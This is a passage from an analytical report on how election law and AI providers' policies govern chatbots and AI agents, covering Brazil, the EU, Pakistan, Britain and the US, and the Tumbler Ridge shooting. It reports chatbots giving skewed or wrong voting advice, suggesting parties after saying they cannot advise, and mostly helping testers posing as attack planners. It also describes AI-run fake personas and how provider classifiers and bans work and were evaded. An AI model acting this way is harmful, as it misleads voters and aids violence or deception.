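Describing candidates raises the same difficulty. In the BBC's test, Gemini called Freitas a "technical manager" and Zema a "liberal manager". These labels are hardly endorsements, but they might appeal to some voters and put others off. When ITS Rio asked which presidential candidate was best on crime, Claude replied that there was no objective answer and then described several politicians' plans. Exame pointed out that only Lula's entry included a reservation, which was that his security proposal would face resistance in Congress.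 That may have been accurate, and adding an equally damaging remark about each rival would have made the answer look fairer without necessarily making it more truthful.

Studies of ballot papers have found that candidates can gain a few votes from being listed first, mostly when voters know little about them. Seeing Lula's name before Bolsonaro's is unlikely to sway many Brazilians, who know both men well, but the order could matter more in a race for a state legislature. A provider could remove most of the advantage by shuffling the names each time, which is much easier than writing neutral descriptions.

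### From a failed test to a penalty

Brazil has set up a way for independent tests to lead to enforcement. Under an agreement with ITS Rio, the federal prosecution service (MPF) receives the institute's reports and contacts AI providers that have broken the rules (MPF, 2026). The prosecutors' copy of the May report has a case number, so they did receive the findings. A prosecutor's letter may be enough to make a company comply if it wants good relations with the court. If not, the case would probably depend on whether an ordered list counts as ranking, and the provider could cite ITS Rio's own remark that the wording is unclear.

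An open endorsement, like Grok's answers to the BBC, would make a much better first case. The prosecutor would not need the strict reading of the rule, and the company would have to argue either that the reporters had forced the answer or that the court had no power to forbid it. The words "even when requested by the user" weaken the first argument but do not settle what happens when a user deliberately defeats a reasonable safeguard. The ordinance suggests some leniency in that situation, because it calls for providers to prevent and reduce such attempts but does not require them to stop every one.

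Providers must report by December 19 on how they carried out their plans, including any failures and departures from them. That is nearly eight weeks after the date set for run-offs, too late to correct anything in this election, but the reports could help the court revise the rule. However, the ordinance lets companies keep the detailed results of their tests of chatbot safeguards confidential, so outsiders will still depend partly on studies like those of ITS Rio and FGV to check the companies' claims.

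### What voters lose when a chatbot declines to advise

One objection to the rule is that the court is protecting adults from advice they requested and can ignore. A voter with an hour to choose among a dozen candidates might tell a chatbot that she wants shorter hospital queues and lower taxes, and ask who comes closest. The most useful answer would name a candidate, but the rule forbids this even when a voter asks. People with well-informed friends can already get this kind of advice, and a chatbot could offer it to everyone else. Brazilian newspapers are also free to endorse candidates.

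The comparison with newspapers is imperfect. Readers usually know a newspaper's politics, but Theo Araújo, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that voters may assume chatbots are neutral and so examine their answers less critically. Rivals can also see and answer a newspaper's endorsement, whereas slightly slanted chatbot advice in millions of private conversations might go unnoticed. Brazil already requires broadcasters to treat candidates evenly during campaigns, partly because so few companies reach so many people, and the same reasoning applies to the few companies that run popular chatbots.

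The advice in the tests was also poor. ChatGPT's answer to AFP pointed voters to Freitas, who was not a presidential candidate. One of Perplexity's answers in March was that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026. These mistakes weaken the case for letting today's chatbots recommend candidates, but the ban on recommendations does not correct them. A wrong date or an out-of-date party affiliation can mislead a voter just as badly, even though it favours no candidate.

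Eko's finding that answers changed with the voter's politics can be used to argue for or against the ban. A good voting adviser matches people to candidates who share their views, so a progressive voter and a right-wing voter should get different suggestions, but both should get the same answer about whether the voting machines work.

In March, Meta AI followed the safest policy, which left users with little information. It ranked no candidates, told users that the choice was personal and suggested that they research the candidates' proposals, but it gave no links to official sources or news reports. By May it was answering the questions, which suggests that the rule had not deterred Meta from doing so. Across all seven tools, the share of answers that cited official sources rose from 12% to 30%, so chatbots can become more informative while a ban is in force.

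A provider could still give voters much of the useful information without recommending a candidate. If a voter asked about hospital queues, the chatbot could summarise what every registered candidate proposes, in random order, with links to the plans they file with the court. She would have to work out for herself which candidate suits her, and would probably stop reading after the first few summaries. A provider might still worry that an accurate summary of a vague plan "indirectly" disfavours the candidate who wrote it. The court could remove that worry by stating that sourced summaries are lawful, while still banning answers that tell people whom to choose.

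## Which other election rules bind AI systems, and how does free speech limit them?

Brazil's ban applies to companies that offer chatbots and restricts what those chatbots may tell voters. Other governments regulate the AI system before it goes on sale, the campaign that uses it, the platform that carries its messages, or the messages themselves. This choice determines who has to comply and, in the United States, largely determines whether a court would uphold the rule.

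| What the rule regulates | Example | Who must comply | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | EU AI Act, category for influencing votes | Mainly the provider | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| The campaign | Pakistan's draft code on bots and deepfakes | Mainly parties and candidates | Proposed in October 2026 |
| The platform | EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | In force, with new election guidelines in draft |
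| The content | California's two election deepfake laws | People who post, and large platforms | A federal judge struck both down in August 2025 |
| The means of delivery | US rule on AI voices in robocalls | Whoever makes the call | In force since February 2024 |

### The EU's category for systems that influence votes

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk AI systems but sets requirements for their providers, such as risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Point 8(b) of Annex III lists as high-risk AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output voters never encounter directly, such as campaign-planning software. Providers of the systems it covers can generally assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

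The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for classifying an AI system as high-risk because of its use in elections. The provider must intend the system to affect whether or how people vote, and its output must reach people directly. It makes no difference whether the system changes any votes, or whether a party or an advocacy group uses it. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that tries to persuade voters to support a candidate, a system that targets political advertisements and an application that recommends parties. A program that schedules rallies or predicts which donors will give again is not in this high-risk category.

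The secretary's agent would meet both conditions in an EU country, because the secretary set it up to win votes and it writes to voters itself. The company behind the model sold a general-purpose system and did not intend it for this use, but Article 25 of the Act gives the provider's duties to anyone who turns such a system to a high-risk use. The secretary would therefore have to document and test a system built on a model he cannot inspect. A national party could hire someone to do this, but a group of three hundred members would more likely buy a ready-made product or ignore the rule.

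The secretary may be able to avoid the duties by having a volunteer read and send each message. This seems to fit the Commission's exclusion for systems that draft slogans and communications for a party to review and deliver. But the Commission also says that adding a human does not by itself take a system out of the category. If the volunteer approves five hundred messages at a time, there is hardly any review, and a regulator could reasonably treat the agent as writing to voters directly. Splitting the work among several agents would not help, because the Commission would judge linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

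The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027. The duties will therefore not apply during the French presidential election in spring 2027. Systems already on the market by December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and a ban on certain manipulative techniques. That ban applies only where there is significant harm, which a prosecutor would struggle to show if a chatbot had moved a voter's opinion by a few points.

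### Whether a general chatbot counts

Most voters who ask AI for advice will use a general chatbot rather than one built by a party. The Commission's draft guidelines don't count such a chatbot as a voting-advice tool if it clearly declines to give voting advice or gives only neutral, factual information about the election. European Partnership for Democracy, in *Intentionality Unlocked*, interprets this to mean that a chatbot without such safeguards can count as one. The organisation welcomes that result but complains that the draft makes it hard to find. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

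In *AP warns* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how it compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online questionnaires that match voters with parties. According to Firstpost, the chatbots came from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI, and the authority constructed voter profiles to put to them.

The advice was very poor. The comparison covered fifteen parties, according to Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (2026). If the profiles represented all fifteen equally, a perfect adviser would have put one or the other of any two given parties first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots put the PVV or GroenLinks–PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that some parties, including the Christian Democrats, were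 practically invisible even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

The Dutch authority did not think the companies had done this on purpose, and in TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, it attributes the failings to the way chatbots work. The Commission's test concerns what a system is for, so an application that recommends parties is high-risk even if its recommendations are perfectly fair. This weakens any argument a company might make that it never intended to influence anyone. The companies have a better argument in the draft's requirement that a system be directed towards electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A chatbot that also helps with tax returns and recipes could be considered only incidentally capable of such influence.

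The Dutch authority suggested that chatbots offering voting advice could be high-risk. This seems the better reading when a chatbot collects someone's views and names the closest party, since a dedicated application that did the same would be in scope. Erikson found that Claude and ChatGPT often tell users they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party anyway. If a disclaimer were enough to take a chatbot out of the high-risk category, much of the conduct that the Dutch study criticised would be exempt.

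An EU provider could decline to give advice and stay outside the category, or give advice and accept the duties. Brazil's rule does not offer that choice. Declining is much cheaper, so many providers may do that, and European voters could end up with roughly what Brazil wanted. Erikson considers this kind of outcome a loss because existing voting-advice tools mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while chatbots could reach the rest. She would rather keep the advice and have independent auditors test it.

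Audits would probably have caught the pattern in the Dutch study. In a follow-up before the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Audits would do less about this problem, which Erikson attributes to the lack of information about local parties. A provider that can correct a bias towards two national parties still cannot summarise a manifesto that a small group never published.

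### What the EU asks of platforms

The Digital Services Act regulates online services, including those that carry an agent's posts. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create for elections. On August 31, 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a very large search engine, the first chatbot to receive that status. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users a month and that fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's global revenue.

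OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA, almost a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, but the two laws may not cover the same conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only some of its users use. It is unclear whether those duties also apply when a voter asks whom to support and ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

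On November 10, 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on how the largest services should protect elections, which would replace the 2024 version. ABC Color's *Bruselas abre consulta sobre directrices contra 'deepfakes' e injerencia en elecciones* (2026) lists the main recommendations. Platforms would verify new users, limit how many accounts each person can hold, and show the country from which someone runs an account. They would test their recommendation algorithms before every national election and label deepfakes so that the labels remain when people share them. Chatbots and AI search engines would cite reliable official sources, warn users about possible errors, and avoid sources under EU sanctions.

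The account limit most directly affects AI swarms. If a network allowed three accounts per person, the secretary would need the identities of 67 people to run 200 personas. He might borrow or buy them, but each one would add cost and another person who could inform on him. The limit would not affect the single account his agent already uses to post.

The guidelines are not binding, but a company that departs from them has to show that its own measures work equally well. It can do that only if somebody can see what happens on its service. In *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, Quaritsch (2026) examined elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and concluded that outsiders still know too little to judge whether the platforms' measures are sufficient. She also found American companies reluctant to cooperate, and thinks the Trump administration's threats of trade retaliation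 may further weaken their incentive to do so.

EU officials seem less worried about bots than they were. Europa Press' *Bruselas revisa medidas contra injerencias online en campañas electorales* quotes EU sources as saying bots still manipulate algorithms, but much less than in past elections. This may mean older bots are less of a problem, but it is weaker evidence about AI swarms because they would be harder to count.

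### Rules for parties and candidates

Pakistan's election commission has proposed a rule that fits the case of the secretary's forty invented supporters almost exactly. According to Geo News (2026), the draft code of October 2026 would bar parties, candidates and their election agents from using AI bots or automated accounts to create a false impression of public support through fake likes, comments, shares or followers. The commission took comments until November 20.

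The draft code would let a party use AI openly, but the party would have to label AI-made material and disclose at the start of a robocall that a voice is artificial. In December 2023, jailed former prime minister Imran Khan's party played supporters a speech in an AI copy of his voice, which he had authorised. A speech like that would probably be lawful under the draft if it were labelled.

Campaigns would also have to keep records of all their AI material and hand them over on request. A party that secretly runs bots is unlikely to log them, but the duty would give investigators a second offence that is easier to prove, because they would have to show that a record is missing rather than that the party intended to deceive. A larger gap is that the clause on fake engagement covers parties, candidates and election agents, while the clause on deceptive content also covers their supporters.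 A wealthy supporter who ran a swarm of bots without telling the party might therefore not breach the clause on fake engagement.

Pakistan's draft would also restrict legitimate criticism, because it would prohibit deepfakes that are "derogatory" about candidates, judges, the armed forces and other officials, even if nobody believes them. It could apply to a cartoonist who animated a general to mock the army's role in politics. The ban on fake followers doesn't have this problem, because people can express their opinions without fake followers.

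The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires advertisements to show who paid for them and how they were targeted, and limits the use of personal data for targeting. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This is a serious loss for small parties, which often relied on cheap online advertisements to become known. It may also make AI agents more attractive to them, because the regulation deals mainly with paid messages and an agent can reply to strangers for almost nothing.

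### Britain's older laws and new proposals

Britain has no election law specific to AI, but some older rules apply to anything a campaign publishes. The Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it illegal to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. In 2010 an election court removed the MP Phil Woolas from his seat under this rule. The Act also bans false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, if the aim is to help another candidate. A fake like the one of Catherine Connolly in Ireland could break that rule, whatever software produced it. Since 2023, digital campaign material has also had to carry the name and address of whoever is behind it.

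The current proposals focus on other matters. The government introduced its Representation of the People Bill in February 2026, mainly to lower the voting age to 16, change voter registration and tighten the rules on donations. In March, ministers proposed a separate power to amend the Online Safety Act, which they might eventually choose to apply to election chatbots. Before the 2024 general election, the Electoral Reform Society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference* asked the parties to agree guidelines among themselves. Voluntary guidelines could restrain the secretary's party if it signed, but they would not cover the chatbots that voters consult. Erikson cites a finding that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to help decide their vote before the May 2026 local elections.

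Free speech protections would probably not prevent Britain from passing a stricter law. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict expression when this is necessary and proportionate. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's complete ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, though only by nine votes to eight. A government could defend a narrow ban on chatbot recommendations with similar reasoning, because a few companies reach a very large audience. But it would have to explain why it needed the restriction, and there is little evidence of harm. In a thesis on political bots and free expression in the EU, Yardimci (2025) notes that researchers in several fields have studied how bots affect elections but have not established the effect for certain.

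### Why Brazil's ban would struggle in the United States

An American court would start from a much stronger presumption against Brazil's rule. The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. If a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, the government normally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it must. Brazil's rule depends entirely on the message, because it lets chatbots recommend other things, such as restaurants, but not political candidates.

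In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper editor whom Alabama had charged with a crime for publishing an election-day editorial that urged people to vote a certain way. Alabama argued that its law protected voters from last-minute claims that nobody had time to answer. The Court rejected this argument, even though the law applied on only one day. Brazil's ban is not limited to one day. The Court has made exceptions. In 1992 it upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, but that law left people free to campaign everywhere else.

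The ban would also affect the person who asks the question. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans send a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the mail. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates could similarly claim a right to the answer, even if the chatbot has no rights.

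A state could defend the ban by arguing that chatbot advice is often wrong and that millions of people might trust it. The Dutch study would help prove the first point. But a judge would ask why the state had not first tried something milder, such as a warning, a duty to link to official sources or an independent audit. Brazil's rule forbids accurate advice as well as wrong advice, which makes it harder to defend by pointing to chatbots' errors.

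### California's deepfake laws

The best-known American case on AI in elections concerned a parody video that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, which used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. That September, California passed two laws against deceptive election content. AB 2839 let people sue those who knowingly distributed such content in the months around an election, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued, and others later did too, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the social network X.

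Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He accepted that deepfakes threatened elections but thought the law restricted far too much speech, including parody and criticism. The law exempted parody that carried a label, but the label had to be so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025, Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, but under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

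*Kohls v. Bonta* shows that a law against deceptive content is vulnerable if it also catches satire, but a single trial judge decided the case, and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota refused, for procedural reasons, to suspend that state's deepfake law when Kohls and a state legislator challenged it. Section 230 would also help a chatbot company much less than it helped X, because a chatbot's answer is not simply something another user posted. Whether a Brazilian-style ban survived would probably depend on the First Amendment alone.

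### AI voices on the telephone

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded in February by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which forbids the use of an artificial or recorded voice in most calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent.

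This rule also restricts political speech, but it is much easier to defend than California's laws because it applies regardless of whom the voice praises or whether the message is true. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants who wanted to make political robocalls asked the Supreme Court to strike down the restriction on calls to mobile phones. The Court kept the restriction and removed only an exception for calls that collected government debts, because that exception favoured one kind of message. Since a 2025 decision, courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law, but they will probably agree with it because a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" well.

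The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. A state jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. One trial is weak evidence, but in this case officials found it easier to punish how he made the calls than what the voice told voters.

The secretary's agent could avoid the voice rule by sending text instead of speaking. Legislators could write similar rules for text, such as a limit on unsolicited automated messages. Pakistan's ban on faked engagement would have a better chance in an American court than its ban on derogatory deepfakes, because it targets invented supporters and applies equally to every party's message. It might still be struck down, because the Supreme Court has held that some lies are protected, and the state would have to show what harm the invented supporters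 caused.

### Is AI output protected speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers what an AI system produces. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does. An AI system has no rights, but the company that builds it chooses what the system will and won't write, and its users have rights to speak and to receive information. On this view, a chatbot's answer resembles a book, which the government may not ban for its opinions even though the book itself has no rights.

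Peter Salib, who supports property rights for some AI systems, takes the opposite position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's answer doesn't express the developer's views, because the developer doesn't choose or even know what the model will write in a given conversation. He says it doesn't express the user's views either, because she asked for it without knowing what it would contain. He worries that if every output counted as speech, courts would obstruct laws against dangerous outputs.

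Courts have not settled whether AI output counts as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves its moderation decisions to AI is still expressing anything itself. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive them. The company agreed to settle in early 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

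Salib's argument is strongest where no human chose the message, but in most election cases someone did. The secretary told his agent to praise a particular candidate, so its posts are close to his own speech, much as a leaflet would be. A general chatbot's recommendation is harder to attribute to anyone, but the voter asked for it, and under *Lamont* her interest in receiving it may be enough to protect it. An agent that took up a cause nobody had given it would have the weakest claim to protection. A state could probably order someone to switch it off without punishing any person's opinion, though its readers might still object.

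The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. OpenAI could cut off Victor Miller's chatbot for breaking the company's rules on campaigning, but a state that ordered OpenAI to do so because of the chatbot's politics would have had to defend the order in court. Officials cannot easily avoid this limit by pressuring a provider in private, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that the government may not coerce a company into suppressing speech.

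## Can AI companies refuse access and monitor use?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can turn customers away, inspect their requests and close their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit some political uses that an American state probably could not ban. But people who lose an account can open another or switch to a different model, including one they run themselves.

If the secretary tries to run the group's AI agent on one of these companies' models, each of the agent's requests has to get past several defences.

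### Opening an account

Sign-up stops very few people, because an email address and a payment card reveal almost nothing about a group's aims. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. Reviewing millions of customers' applications in advance would be hard, but the change means that OpenAI usually learns about misuse only after it has begun.

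Resellers make this harder because a provider may see only the reseller's account and not the people using it. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans unauthorised resale, automated account creation and letting a banned person use somebody else's account.

### What the rules say about campaigning and extremism

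OpenAI prohibits "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls or draft a speech for a person to give, but not to write messages for particular groups of voters, even if a human reviews them first. The secretary therefore could not comply with the policy by having a volunteer approve the agent's messages.

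Anthropic also used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content, but it relaxed that rule in 2025. The current policy has no general ban on campaigning and focuses on deception. It bars mass automated messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin", fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", and false information about candidates or voting. Agents that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI.

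| What the secretary wants the AI system to do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for the candidate to give | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write to voters at scale, openly as an AI system | Banned | No specific ban |
| Write to voters at scale while posing as a human | Banned | Banned |
| Invent forty supporters | Banned | Banned |
| Recruit for a violent extremist group | Banned | Banned |

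OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce than Anthropic's, because mass campaign messages break it whether or not they deceive anyone. But it also forbids a party with three volunteers from using ChatGPT to answer voters' questions, even if the party discloses that it is using AI. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic's rule allows the small party to do this, but Anthropic may struggle to tell an honest campaign from a deceptive one. The company can see the text that an AI agent writes, but not necessarily whether the agent's social media profile says that it is an AI system.

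The companies differ less on violent extremism. OpenAI bans use of its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". Anthropic forbids customers to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", or to provide material support for organisations or individuals associated with them. If the secretary's group were violent and the agent did only routine work, such as keeping its membership list, Anthropic's ban on material support would cover that work more clearly than OpenAI's wording would, though OpenAI would probably close the account too.

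### When the model refuses

Training can lead a model to decline a request before any employee knows about it. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It still wants them to discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons.

Independent tests suggest that refusals are unreliable. Tech Against Terrorism got usable information from about a third of its requests. In late 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN journalists posed as teenage boys planning attacks on targets such as schools and politicians. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested usually helped. Perplexity and Meta AI almost always did, while Anthropic's Claude refused about two-thirds of the time. The two tests used different requests and scoring,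 so they don't show whether chatbots are improving. Providers have also replaced many of the models since then.

Both tests mostly covered what a chatbot tells a person. AgentHarm, a set of tests released in 2024, gave AI agents harmful tasks to carry out with tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about half of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%. Those models are now very old, but the differences between companies were large in both years, so a persistent user might get help just by trying another chatbot.

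Refusals would also fail to stop much of a recruiter's work. A friendly message to a lonely man who likes football contains nothing objectionable, even if the sender plans to invite him to join a violent group in three months. A model could recognise the purpose from the agent's instructions, but only if they stated it.

### Classifiers and human reviewers

Providers therefore also look for patterns across messages. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the case, close the account or investigate further. OpenAI says it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Anthropic can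 also warn customers or limit their use without closing their accounts.

Human review is necessary because very few users are planning violence, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. If p is the share of users who are planning an attack, d the share of planners that the classifier flags, and f the share of other users that it flags by mistake, then the proportion of flagged users who are really planning an attack is

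pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 planners and almost 100,000 innocent users, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. If reviewers then clear 99% of the flagged innocent users and 10% of the flagged planners, about 1,000 innocent users and 81 planners remain flagged. Closing all these accounts would inconvenience the innocent users, but sending police to all their homes would be much more serious.

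Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a provider can identify a credible threat only by analysing behaviour over several sessions, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. A provider would therefore have to examine more of its users' private conversations to make fewer mistakes.

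### What the companies have caught

OpenAI said in its October 2025 threat report that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in fraud and hacking as well as political influence. Its June 2025 report described one operation that posted in German about Germany's 2025 federal election. The operation had about 27,000 followers on X but fewer than 2,000 subscribers on Telegram. Follower counts are a poor measure of reach, because some followers may be fake and others may never see the posts.

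In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Its operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their content went viral. The service was close to an AI swarm, except that people still ran it and chose its aims.

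OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI also learned from these editing requests about a much larger operation, apparently with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

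These reports cover only the operations the companies detected and chose to publish, so a rise in published cases could mean more abuse or better detection. The companies seldom explain in detail what first led them to an operation, presumably because this would help others avoid detection. Most of the published cases concern governments, fraudsters and hackers. But Juelich's interviewees said Boko Haram had used mainstream AI tools for years, so the companies probably missed this use or did not disclose it.

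Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, almost 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so readers cannot tell from it how many extremists the company found.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. No extremist group is known to have been involved, but the case shows the danger of an AI company banning a user without telling the police.

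OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its monitoring flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026)). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided against it. The company said her activity did not appear to meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

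Van Rootselaar then got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found the account only after the police had named her.

Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited her home several times and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or they might have seen it as one more sign of a troubled teenager. But they could have combined it with information that OpenAI did not have. Roblox, an online gaming platform, had also banned her over a game that simulated a shooting spree, and posts attributed to her on another site described her interest in violent videos.

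### When should a provider tell the police?

The word "imminent" is the main problem with OpenAI's threshold. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may well have been right that it was not imminent in June. But Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports, citing the magazine Mother Jones, that OpenAI closed the shooter's first account because she had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall. If so, OpenAI knew of a possible target long before anyone could have called the danger imminent.

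A provider that waits for signs of an imminent threat may never see any. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the shooter's use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). OpenAI cites these figures in its defence, but they also suggest that the most useful warning signs may come months before an attack, while the user is still sending many messages.

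OpenAI has since changed how it judges cases. In April 2026 it said it notifies police of an "imminent and credible risk", and that a case can meet its criteria even if the user never states the target, means and timing. Staff can therefore infer an imminent danger from weaker evidence, but they still can't report a credible danger that is months away. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve its detection of people who return after a ban.

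Anthropic's *Usage Policy* commits the company to report child sexual abuse material and cases where a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. The policy makes no similar commitment about terrorism or other violence, but does not rule out reporting them.

There are serious reasons to keep the threshold high. CityNews reports that OpenAI worries an unannounced police visit can distress someone and invade their privacy. In TechCentral.ie, the civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma warns that biased tools may flag minorities more often. People might also stop telling chatbots about their mental health, including some who would have been helped by a calm reply.

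Reporting users from political groups carries another danger, because many governments call their peaceful opponents terrorists. A provider that reported every user the local authorities considered extremist could get dissidents imprisoned. A rule that works in Canada might therefore be unsafe elsewhere, and a provider would have to consider what the police were likely to do with a user's name.

A better threshold would probably drop the requirement of imminence but still require a credible plan, shown by a specific target, preparations or access to weapons. Extreme opinions alone would not be enough. In California, therapists have a similar duty when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable victim, even if the threat is not imminent. Sharma objects that therapists have training and professional duties that AI companies lack. Some have proposed that an independent body receive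 and assess reports before the police do, which would partly answer her objection. It would also spare some of the 1,000 innocent people in the earlier calculation a visit from the police.

### What courts and legislators have done since

Families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI in California. They say it should have alerted the police, and that two employees who reviewed the account had considered the threat credible. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that the First Amendment protects the conversations and that it had no duty to warn anyone. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) explains that OpenAI does not think the standard for psychotherapists should apply to it. The law professor Bryan Choi told TechCentral.ie that current law does not recognise the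 same special relationship between a chatbot and its user. So the families may lose on this point even if the judge thinks OpenAI made a bad decision.

On December 3 the judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep all the chat logs secret and ordered their release, with limited redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law and on the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, chatbot conversations may have less legal protection than email.

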